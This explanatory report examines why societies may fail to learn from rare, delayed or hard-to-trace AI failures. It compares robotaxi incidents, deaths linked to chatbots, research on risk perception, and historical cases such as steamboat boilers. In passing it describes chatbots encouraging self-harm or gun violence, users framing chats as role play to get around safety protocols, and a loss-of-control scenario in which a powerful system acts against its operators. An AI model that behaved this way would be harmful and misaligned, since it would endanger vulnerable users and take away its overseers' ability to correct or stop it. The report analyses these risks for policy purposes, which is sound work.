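# Why societies may fail to learn from AI failures: public responses to immediate and long-term risks

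## The argument and the terms it uses

People have mostly made technologies safer by reacting to the harm that those technologies did. Engineers study a crash and change the design. Customers leave a firm whose product hurt someone, courts award damages, and legislators eventually write a rule. Aviation and road traffic both became safer in this way. Researchers disagree about how well the same habit will serve for artificial intelligence (AI), whose possible failures run from a wrong answer in a chat window to the loss of human control over a powerful system. Some of them argue that it will work for many AI failures and will miss some of the worst. The argument has six premises:

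1. Societies correct technologies mainly through feedback, meaning information about a harm that reaches those who could prevent the next one.
2. The correction is roughly in proportion to the danger when harms are frequent, quick, visible and traceable.
3. The correction falls short when harms are rare, delayed or hard to trace.
4. Some of the gravest AI failures are rare, delayed or hard to trace.
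5. Customers, investors, insurers and courts receive the same weak signal as everyone else, so markets and lawsuits do not make up the shortfall.
6. Some of these failures are permanent, and no later correction can put them right.

The conclusion is that failures of this kind call for forward-looking regulation, meaning rules that require precautions based on tests, forecasts or analogies before harm has occurred.

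The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes the argument in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), and so do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race towards AI smarter than humans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the argument, partly because they expect market forces to give firms enough reason to be careful in many cases. The economist Joshua Gans also doubts it in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), because people may discover some harms only by using the technology.

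### Where the premises come from

The distinction between dangers people learn from and those they do not predates current concern about AI. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) observed that humans developed their habits for handling danger by trial and error, through long experience with recurring disasters. His examples include poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the Bhopal gas leak. He argued that neither evolution nor culture has produced a comparable way to handle a disaster that would end or permanently cripple humanity.

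*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) gives the clearest general statement of the idea. In the "tragedy of the commons", each user of a shared resource has a reason to take too much, and the resource runs down. Societies can escape this because they experience the damage and learn to organise against it. In the "tragedy of the uncommons", people misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophes. One cause is the "unavailability heuristic", which leads people to underestimate these dangers because they have no examples to recall. Another is "mass numbing", the failure of concern to grow with the number of victims. A third is "underdeterrence", since the threat of later punishment does little to restrain anyone if the catastrophe would cause more damage than the culprit could pay for, or destroy the courts.

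In the same article, Wiener argues that the inability to learn from experience is a better justification for precaution than uncertainty, which people often cite. Much of the later dispute depends on this point. Uncertainty about a danger may be a good reason to go ahead and find out, provided that finding out does little harm and the lesson arrives in time. If the lesson would come only with the catastrophe, or never, going ahead teaches nothing useful. Wiener still wants careful analysis before any precaution, because a measure against one catastrophe can raise the odds of another.

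Premises 4 and 5 apply this to AI. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) write that many risks from the most advanced AI are unobserved and that analysts have not anticipated them. They attribute this partly to what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Kolt adds that lawmakers, like other people, systematically overlook unlikely events with very large consequences, and that AI developers bear only a fraction of the cost when harm is spread thinly over many people.

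Premise 6 relies on Bostrom's distinction between endurable and terminal harms. People can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, however terrible, while a terminal harm destroys them or cripples them permanently. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh drew the same distinction in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He said that economists are used to recessions, floods and wars, after which output falls and then rebounds, but that there would be no rebound after extinction.

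Premise 5 addresses the objection that investors and courts will step in even if voters and officials learn badly from rare disasters. Premise 6 addresses the suggestion that society can learn from the first disaster and prevent the second. The six premises do not quite establish the conclusion without a further assumption, that tests and forecasts give regulators enough information about failures nobody has seen for the resulting rules to do more good than harm. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge this assumption in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They argue that a rule restricting activity because of anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than one responding to harm already seen, and they would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

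The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because a person could accept every premise and still want only ordinary liability law to apply to most AI products.

### Feedback, latency and attribution

Feedback, in the sense of premise 1, requires somebody to notice a harm, connect it with a cause, and tell a person who can change something. This process worked in an early episode with the chatbot ChatGPT. Soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022, users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, began posting answers written by the chatbot. As Kolt recounts, the answers looked reliable but were often wrong, and the site could not check them one by one, so it banned them all. The errors were numerous and surfaced quickly, and the site's staff could see them, knew their source, and had the power to act.

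Latency is the time between an act and the appearance of the harm it causes. It may be minutes for a wrong answer about code, but it can be decades for a disease that follows exposure to a chemical, by which time the managers who made the decision have retired and the product is widely used. Because latency is measured from the act, a decision made while training a model can have a long latency even if the eventual failure takes only an afternoon.

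Attribution means establishing that a given system or developer caused a given harm. Kolt gives the example of a tool that writes computer code. If a programmer uses the tool and the code contains a security flaw, the people harmed are the users of the finished software, who may never have heard of the tool. They will struggle to show that the tool's developer was at fault, and the programmer who failed to check the code may also be liable.

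A harm can be attributed in this sense, clearly enough for a court, while engineers still do not know what went wrong inside the system. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise this gap. When fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring beside a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material, and they changed the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that an AI company whose model misbehaves knows whose model it is, but retrains it until the behaviour becomes uncommon without finding the underlying fault.

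Market feedback is the part of this process that affects a firm financially, through lost customers, a falling share price, lawsuits and higher insurance costs after a failure. It too depends on people noticing the harm and tracing it to its cause, because a customer who does not know that a product caused the harm has no reason to leave.

### Calibrated beliefs and calibrated responses

The standard for "falls short" in premise 3 is a calibrated response, meaning one whose strength is proportional to the expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose one hazard kills two people every month, or 24 a year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, or an expected 100 deaths a year. A calibrated response to the second hazard would be about four times as strong as the response to the first. Yet the first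 hazard provides a dozen events a year to learn from, while the second has a 99.5 percent chance of not occurring at all in fifty years.

Professional risk managers use a similar idea. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) takes from their field the principle of proportionality, which holds that the effort put into managing a risk should reflect the level of the risk. If people exaggerate a danger, the precautions may do more harm than the danger itself and deprive everyone of the technology's benefits. An organisation can also examine a risk closely and decide to tolerate it, and that can be a calibrated response. There is some dispute about what counts as proportionate, since Kolt would have governments give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

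Having calibrated beliefs about a risk is different from responding to it well. A forecaster has calibrated beliefs if, for example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10 percent chance happens. A legislator might correctly put the chance of some disaster at 1 percent and still do nothing, because no voter asks for action and the burden of acting would fall before the next election. An airline passenger may wildly overestimate the danger of a crash and still respond about right, by fastening a seat belt. So a survey showing that the public worries about AI does not establish that anyone is doing enough about it. Similarly, if people misjudge a probability in an experiment, their government may still choose the right precaution.

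It also matters who is responding. An individual can stop using a chatbot, the firm behind it can retrain or withdraw it, voters can punish a government that let the harm happen, and a regulator can write a rule or take away a licence. They have different information. The firm has its own records, which may never become public, while voters mostly have the news. They also lose different things if they guess wrong. Stack Overflow's ban was a quick and sensible response by one company to another company's product, but it placed no duty on OpenAI. A society can respond vigorously at one of these levels and hardly at all at the others, so evidence about how consumers respond is only weak evidence about how regulators will.

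### Four harms compared

Premises 2 and 3 depend on four properties, which AI harms combine in quite different ways. In the comparison below, a robotaxi is a self-driving taxi, and loss of control means a powerful system acting against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop.

| Harm | Frequency | Delay | Visibility | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi collision | Regular across a large fleet | Seconds | High: damage, witnesses, video | High: vehicle logs, one operator |
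| Chatbot that encourages self-harm | Rare per user, recurrent across millions of users | Days to months | Mixed: the injury is visible, the conversation private | Contested: chat logs may survive, but other causes are usually present |
| Gradual loss of skills among users | Widespread if it happens, slight in each case | Years | Low until people must work without the tool | Low: many tools and many other causes |
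| Loss of control over a powerful system | Rare in its severe form | Unknown: hours to years after the decisive choice | Possibly low until late | Uncertain: depends on surviving records |

These are rough judgements, and the last row is the most open to dispute, but they show that feedback can be weak for unrelated reasons. Skill loss would be common, but it might affect each user so slightly and slowly that nobody complains. Loss of control might be sudden and, at the end, unmistakable, but there are few earlier cases to learn from. A remedy for one weakness may do nothing for the other. Long-running studies of how well doctors or programmers work without their tools could reveal a slow decline in skill, but they can't provide a record of events that have not yet happened.

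The chatbot case falls between the extremes. Injury or death is conspicuous and may come soon after the conversation, and there have been enough cases that Kolt mentions them, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. But it is hard to show what the chatbot contributed to the decision of a person who was perhaps already ill.

### Short-term and long-term risks

The common division of AI dangers into "short-term" (or "near-term") and "long-term" suits this report poorly. The robotaxi and the chatbot would both count as short-term, though one harm is far easier to trace than the other. Loss of control usually counts as long-term because it seems to require very advanced systems, yet once such a system exists, the harm could arrive within hours. Skill loss could fit either category because it comes from products already on sale but takes years to appear.

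Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found the same confusion across the research literature. They separated four dimensions that the two labels conflate: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their impacts lie, how certain and well understood those impacts are, and how extreme they are. One definition they examined identified "near-term" issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but "long-term" issues by the capability of the technology. The confusion also affected one exchange in which a critic answered warnings about superhuman AI with a survey showing that experts did not expect it soon, and two other researchers had to point out that the warnings never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone also worried that a two-way division leads researchers to neglect the lasting effects of fairly ordinary systems, such as skill loss.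 Their four dimensions do not include traceability, so even careful use of the labels leaves out one of the properties on which premises 2 and 3 depend.

The labels have also become the names of two camps. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, called in an open letter for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Center for AI Safety followed with a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many researchers in AI ethics objected, and Sætra and Danaher collect several replies. Ryan Calo wanted attention on harms already happening, such as those to privacy and the environment. Mark Riedl pointed out that research money and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson called existential risk a "fantasy" that distracts from real issues.

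Sætra and Danaher think the two sets of concerns need not compete, because companies handle immediate and long-term risks together all the time. A chemical manufacturer has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the day when its carbon-heavy business stops being viable. A competent board would not ignore the second task because of the first. Sætra and Danaher suggest placing AI risks on a grid of likelihood against impact, where discrimination by automated systems is a near-certain but smaller harm and human extinction is an unlikely harm of the largest scale. They also borrow from a 1989 article two mistakes to avoid, the "non-perception" of real dangers and the "conjuring up" of imaginary ones. Each camp fears that the other is making one of these mistakes.

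This shows that the categories don't exclude each other, but two sources of conflict remain. The first is that money and official attention may be scarce, a factual question that Sætra and Danaher leave the two sides to debate. The second is that a remedy for one risk can worsen another. Narayanan and Kapoor note that keeping powerful AI in few hands might help contain a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, but worsens the dangers of concentrated power. Spreading the technology widely has the opposite effects. The grid also has a weakness, because using it requires an estimate of how likely each harm is, and Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that this is often extremely difficult for existential threats.

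## How people respond to immediate and visible harms

Premise 2 holds that people correct a technology roughly in proportion to the danger when its harms are frequent, quick, visible and traceable. If that is right, people will more or less correct most everyday AI failures as they occur, and only the remaining failures need forward-looking regulation. Research on expert judgement gives the premise some support, and regulators have dealt quickly with robotaxis. But people have also overreacted to visible harms, and steamboat boilers in the United States exploded for decades before Congress passed an effective law.

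### Judgement trained by quick feedback

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting a professional's quick judgement. The surroundings must be regular enough that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback. Kahneman had studied experts' errors and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in moments, and they were surprised to agree. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot an infection before the blood test turns positive. Stock pickers don't meet both conditions, because any reliable public sign of a share's future price would already be reflected in the price.

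The same person can be skilled at one task and unskilled at a related one. Kahneman and Klein mention finance professionals and intelligence analysts, who get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, while the feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success at short-term judgements makes them overconfident about long-term ones. Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. The hunches kept coming true because the physician did not wash between patients and so spread the disease.

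Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who have become well calibrated through feedback. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American forecasting programmes that forecasters could attach reliable probabilities to rain. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, later checked almost 13 million rain forecasts against two years of records from 734 weather stations. In the cooler half of the year, the US National Weather Service's next-day forecasts gave an average 20.1 percent chance of rain, and rain fell 21.8 percent of the time. Its forecasts for three days ahead averaged only 16.8 percent. Part of that shortfall may be an artefact, because the service's website generally omitted 10 percent chances and the researchers counted missing figures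 as zero.

Forecasts can be right on average even when the individual forecasts are poor. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, therefore checked a commercial broadcaster's forecasts separately at each stated probability. Near-term forecasts between 40 and 90 percent matched how often it rained, but those below 30 or above 90 percent did not, and overall the channel overstated the chance of rain. One possible reason is that viewers complain more about unexpected rain than about an unexpected dry day. If so, the channel was getting plenty of feedback, but the feedback reflected what viewers complained about rather than how accurate the forecasts were.

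This evidence supports premise 2 for people who repeatedly see the outcomes of their own decisions, such as engineers, fleet operators and perhaps inspectors. It supports the premise less well for voters and legislators, who make few decisions about any one technology and hear about its failures mainly from the news, which does not report the days when nothing went wrong.

### Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxis ought to be a favourable case for learning from AI failures, since their collisions are quick, visible and easy to trace. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary. According to *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, by the neurosurgeon Slotkin, the Cruise car ran her over, failed to sense her underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet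 as it pulled over, which it was programmed to do after a collision.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company's report to federal regulators had left out the dragging, and prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record. Cruise settled in November 2024, agreeing to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and accept three years of federal oversight. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition.

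It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the injury. Slotkin notes that the initial impact was not Cruise's fault, and the woman survived. But regulators depend heavily on what operators report, so they have good reason to punish a false report severely even when the harm was limited. GM might also have given up on an expensive business anyway.

The response was also selective. Cruise's larger rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept its permits and continued to grow. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo's own figures, cited by Slotkin, show that over more than 220 million miles its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers on the same roads. Peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions.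 Driverless Waymos had been in crashes that killed two people, and were not at fault in either.

In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway trips in several cities after some of its cars had driven into construction zones. In June it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because the software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The repair did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), and Waymo then restricted freeway trips in its other markets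 too. At the end of the month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, whereas human drivers kill about 115 Americans on an average day. Slotkin thinks this double standard leads to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. But the freeway ban comes fairly close to a calibrated response, so it is a poor example of that double standard. Waymo opened freeways to passengers around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in 2025, so its excellent overall record is weak evidence of how its cars behave beside a road crew at freeway speed. ABC News reported in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) that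 the DMV restricted the kind of driving that had gone wrong, let the cars stay on ordinary streets, and required evidence of a working fix before they could return to freeways.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Families of people who confided in a chatbot before dying have often found the messages only after the death. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks discussing his fears about the climate with a chatbot on the app Chai. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida took his own life after discussing suicide with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October, in the first such case to get wide attention in the United States. The company announced new protections for minors the same day, and in November 2025 it stopped open-ended chats for users under 18.

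The parents of a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025 sued OpenAI in August. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls at the end of September. By then, state legislators were also acting. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force from January 2026, also requires reminders for minors to take breaks and lets injured users sue.

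On 3 December 2026, 21 state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that they cited links between AI chats and a mass shooting in Canada, as well as suicides in Florida and Texas. They want chatbots to withhold information that could facilitate gun violence and to follow a "crisis protocol" when a user combines an interest in firearms with violent or suicidal intent. Users could not turn off the protocol by calling the conversation a role play. Staff would review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to the police or crisis teams, and companies would publish and audit their firearm policies. These requests are not binding.

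| Harm | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise collision, October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's permits | 22 days |
| | GM stops funding the robotaxi business | 14 months |
| Waymo freeway incidents, May 2026 | Recall of almost 4,000 vehicles | About 1 month |
| Waymo freeway incidents, November 2026 | California's freeway ban | 6 days |
| Death in Florida, February 2024 | Lawsuit and new protections at Character.AI | 8 months |
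| | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | 21 months |
| | California's chatbot law in force | 22 months |
| | Prosecutors' letters | 33 months |
| Death in California, April 2025 | Parental controls at OpenAI | 5 months |

Part of the difference is due to how visible and traceable the harms were, as premise 2 would predict, and part is due to the law. A company needs a permit to run driverless cars in California, so the DMV could act in days by withdrawing or amending one. No official had comparable power over chatbots, and the families had to find the messages, find lawyers and sue. California set up the permit system before driverless taxis had injured anyone, so the quickest reaction in the table owed a good deal to forward-looking regulation.

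The response to a harm can be slow when there is no permit to withdraw, as with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Tesla crashed with Autopilot engaged. The death was highly publicised, and there was no doubt about which company had made the system. Weeks before the crash, an automation expert who later became a senior adviser at the federal highway safety agency had urged a Senate committee to regulate AI in vehicles. Neither the plea nor the death led the government to act, the adviser wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, and by the time of writing at least 25 confirmed deaths in the United States had been linked to automotive AI. The agency did investigate Brown's crash, but closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. In December 2023, more than seven years after the crash, Tesla recalled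 about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention.

It is much harder to judge whether the response to deaths linked to chatbots is proportionate, because nobody knows how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which at the time meant more than a million people a week. Some of them may have got help they would not have sought elsewhere. The measures have clearly followed the details of recent cases. Companies added controls for teenagers after teenagers died, and prosecutors asked for rules about guns after the shootings.

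### Vivid causes of death and the sense of dread

People misjudge how often even familiar dangers kill. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the yearly deaths from 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that about 50,000 people a year died in motor vehicle accidents. That group's typical estimate was about 560 deaths for tornadoes, which killed about 90 people a year; about 500 for asthma, which killed nearly 1,900; and about 1,500 for diabetes, which killed about 39,000. Respondents also thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed about fifteen times as many.

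Part of this result needs no special explanation, because people who are unsure about a list of numbers tend to guess too high for the small ones and too low for the large ones. But this tendency can't explain why people put tornadoes ahead of asthma. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed such reversals largely to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. News coverage supplies the examples. In *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*, Barbara Combs and Slovic (1979) found that two American newspapers carried about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease, even though disease killed almost a hundred times as many people.

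The economists Daniel Benjamin and William Dougan objected in 1997 that people mostly know about the risks to others their own age. When they compared the same estimates with death rates for the respondents' age group, much of the apparent bias disappeared. The original figures may therefore overstate how badly people judge their own risks. The original comparison still matters for public policy, because voters deciding which dangers deserve money and laws have to consider the deaths of strangers of all ages.

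Besides misjudging numbers, people react to features of a danger other than its death toll. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarised surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities. One cluster of qualities, which Slovic called dread, included a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, and an unfair split between those who benefit and those who bear the risk. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings of risk followed expected deaths much more closely. Slovic did not think the public was simply wrong, since control and fairness are reasonable things to care about. But a response that follows dread will often be out of proportion to expected harm, and it can go far beyond the damage done, as happened with nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

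### The roads after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, dread led many Americans to stop flying. Some drove instead, even though driving was far more likely to kill them. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that driving the length of a typical non-stop flight was about 65 times as risky as flying it. For flying to become equally dangerous, a disaster on the scale of September 11 would have had to happen about once a month.

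In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the same months in earlier years. He estimated that there were about 350 extra deaths after the September 11 attacks, more than the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. A 2006 follow-up covered a full year and raised the estimate to about 1,500. In *Driving Fatalities After 9/11* (2009), Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon allowed for weather, traffic and economic conditions and estimated about 2,300 extra deaths over a longer period.

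Jenny Su and colleagues disagreed about the cause in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009). They found no nationwide rise beyond what earlier trends would predict, but traffic deaths had gone up in the Northeast, close to the attacks, along with citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 that driving had increased most near New York and in states where a car was a practical substitute for a plane. After the 2004 bombings of commuter trains in Madrid, however, Alejandro López-Rousseau (2005) found that Spaniards took fewer trains but did not drive more, and there was no surge in road deaths.

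It seems fairly clear that avoiding flights increased American road deaths, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Even the highest estimate is small compared with the roughly 42,000 people who died on American roads each year at the time. Still, travellers reacted at once to an extremely visible harm, and many probably increased their risk of dying. They had little chance to learn this from experience, since hardly anyone who drove instead of flying would have seen a bad result.

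### How alarm spreads

People's misjudgements of risk often reinforce each other, though they might cancel out if people formed their opinions separately. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explained why in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). Someone who knows little about a danger takes other people's concern as evidence that it is serious. When that person voices concern too, others treat it as further evidence, even though it is just as poorly informed. People who have doubts may keep quiet so as not to seem callous, which makes agreement appear wider than it is. Activists, journalists and companies can start or steer the process by publicising a striking case. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade, and argued that it pushes governments to spend heavily on small risks while larger ones get little attention. A cascade can also persuade people that a real danger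 is nothing to worry about.

Waymo had a milder incident in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to a third of San Francisco's traffic signals. Its cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests piled up faster than the staff could answer. Videos of stranded cars spread online, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. This was reasonable, since stopped cars can block ambulances. But the videos didn't show how many cars had kept moving. Slotkin reports that Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections with no crashes or injuries.

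### Steamboat boilers

The history of steamboat boiler explosions in the United States suggests that visible harm does not always bring prompt correction. The explosions often happened within sight of a dock, and the historian Louis Hunter estimated that they killed some 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Alabama required inspections from 1826, and five neighbouring or western states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective, because each applied only within its own state.

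Congress acted on steamboat safety when particular disasters shocked it. The explosion of the *Aetna* in 1824 led to a bill that failed, and the loss of the *Helen McGregor* in 1830, which killed some 60 people, led to a research grant. Congress passed a law in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law was weak because it gave no criteria for inspections and boat owners paid the inspectors $5 a visit. Congress replaced it with an effective law in August 1852, about a month after the steamboat *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson. The new law required inspectors to test every boiler each year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and to license engineers and pilots.

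Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, used new estimates of how far people travelled to measure the two laws' effects on the western rivers. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law and a large one from the 1852 law. From 1853 to 1860, boiler explosions occurred at a little over a third of the rate that the earlier trend predicted.

That earlier trend was itself downward, which complicates the usual story of neglect. Between the late 1820s and about 1850, explosions per million person-miles fell by about four-fifths. Boilermakers and crews had been gradually improving their equipment, for instance by adding a separate pump that kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was docked. But traffic grew so much over the same period that the number of explosions on these rivers rose from about three a year to about fourteen, which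 gave newspaper readers good reason to think travel was becoming more dangerous.

Seeing a boiler explode also taught people surprisingly little about the cause. Everyone could attribute an explosion to a particular boat, but learning what to change took experiments. One popular theory was that water inside the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this in the 1830s with experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. Confusion continued until the federal Patent Office circulated long extracts in 1849, a decade or more after the experiments.

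### Fast or proportionate

Visible harms do seem to bring a faster response where somebody already has the power to act, as the DMV did. But the response can be too strong or too weak. Travellers avoided flying after September 2001 even though it was safer than the alternative, while Congress went a generation without passing a serious boiler inspection law. People who work with a technology every day have done better than the public or legislators, as one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

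Car safety shows that public responses also depend heavily on whether the benefits are visible. From 1974, American regulators required a device that kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. The device worked, but it infuriated drivers (a bag of groceries could set it off), and Congress outlawed it within a year. Drivers had all experienced the annoyance but couldn't identify anyone the device had saved. Airbags fared better, even though early ones inflated with enough force to kill some children and small adults in minor crashes. Regulators kept the airbags and allowed carmakers to reduce the force, which was sensible because airbags saved far more people than they killed.

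Working out how often a technology causes harm requires data on both the harm and how much people use the technology. Much of this data is missing for AI products. Slotkin points out that a federal order requires operators of autonomous vehicles to report their crashes but not the miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its rivals have so far not provided comparable detail. Chatbot companies hold the usage figures and conversation logs needed for a similar calculation, and no general rule requires them to share these with anyone who could do it.

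## Why rare failures teach too little

Robotaxi crashes and boiler explosions happened often enough for people to count them. Many of the worst failures would happen much less often, and rarity alone can prevent people from learning, even when a harm is quick, visible and easy to trace. Someone who judges a rare danger from experience will usually have seen nothing go wrong. In laboratory experiments, such people tend to take more risk than those who have read the odds, who tend to err the other way and give the rare event too much weight. How the public, officials and developers respond to a rare AI failure may therefore depend on how each learned about it.

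### Seeing outcomes and reading odds

Psychologists distinguish decisions from description, which people base on stated outcomes and probabilities, from decisions from experience, which they base only on outcomes they have seen. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the difference with a childhood vaccine. Parents can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after receiving it. Their doctor knows the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure. The parents and the doctor may therefore disagree about the vaccine despite accepting the same facts.

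The researchers gave 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel, choices between pairs of gambles. Each student faced three of six problems. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed them one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could make as many free draws as they liked before choosing which gamble to play once for real money.

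| Option worth more on average | Alternative | Chose the first option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 (problem 1) | Certain win of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| Certain loss of 3 (problem 3) | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 (problem 6) | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

In problems 1 and 6, people who had sampled chose as if the rare event mattered less than its probability warranted. This helped them in problem 1, where the rare event was winning nothing, and hurt them in problem 6, where it was the big prize. In problem 3, which most resembles a decision about a disaster, 72 percent of the students who had sampled accepted the chance of a large loss, twice the share among those who had read the odds.

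The students who sampled made a median of only 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button. As a result, 78 percent of them met the rare event less often than its probability would suggest. This is expected with small samples. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 percent chance of some event, they will see the event twice on average. But about 392 people will see it once or never, 285 exactly twice, and 323 more often. The average is still two because some people in the last group see it four or five times.

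The gambles were for small sums, and Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 20 percent or less as rare. People might search harder if more were at stake. But the students could always click to see another outcome, which nobody can do with a nuclear accident or a pandemic.

### The arithmetic of quiet periods

Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of getting through 30 years without it is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent, so most people could work an entire career without seeing it. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* shows that most samples of size *k* will miss an event with probability *p* on each occasion if *k* is less than log(0.5)/log(1 − *p*). For a 1 percent yearly risk, most periods of up to 68 years will be free of the disaster.

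Thirty calm years provide some evidence about the risk, but on their own they rule out only yearly risks above roughly 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. If the yearly risk were about 9.5 percent, a calm this long would happen only 5 percent of the time, since (1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 percent in the same way would take about 300 calm years.

Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of a disaster is equally likely to be zero or 1 percent. After 30 years without a disaster, they should still think there is about a 43 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent, down from 50. If they had instead thought 1 percent and 10 percent equally likely, the same 30 years should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50 percent to about 5. A long quiet period is therefore much weaker evidence against a small risk than against a large one. But even a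 small risk means a great deal of expected harm if the disaster is large enough.

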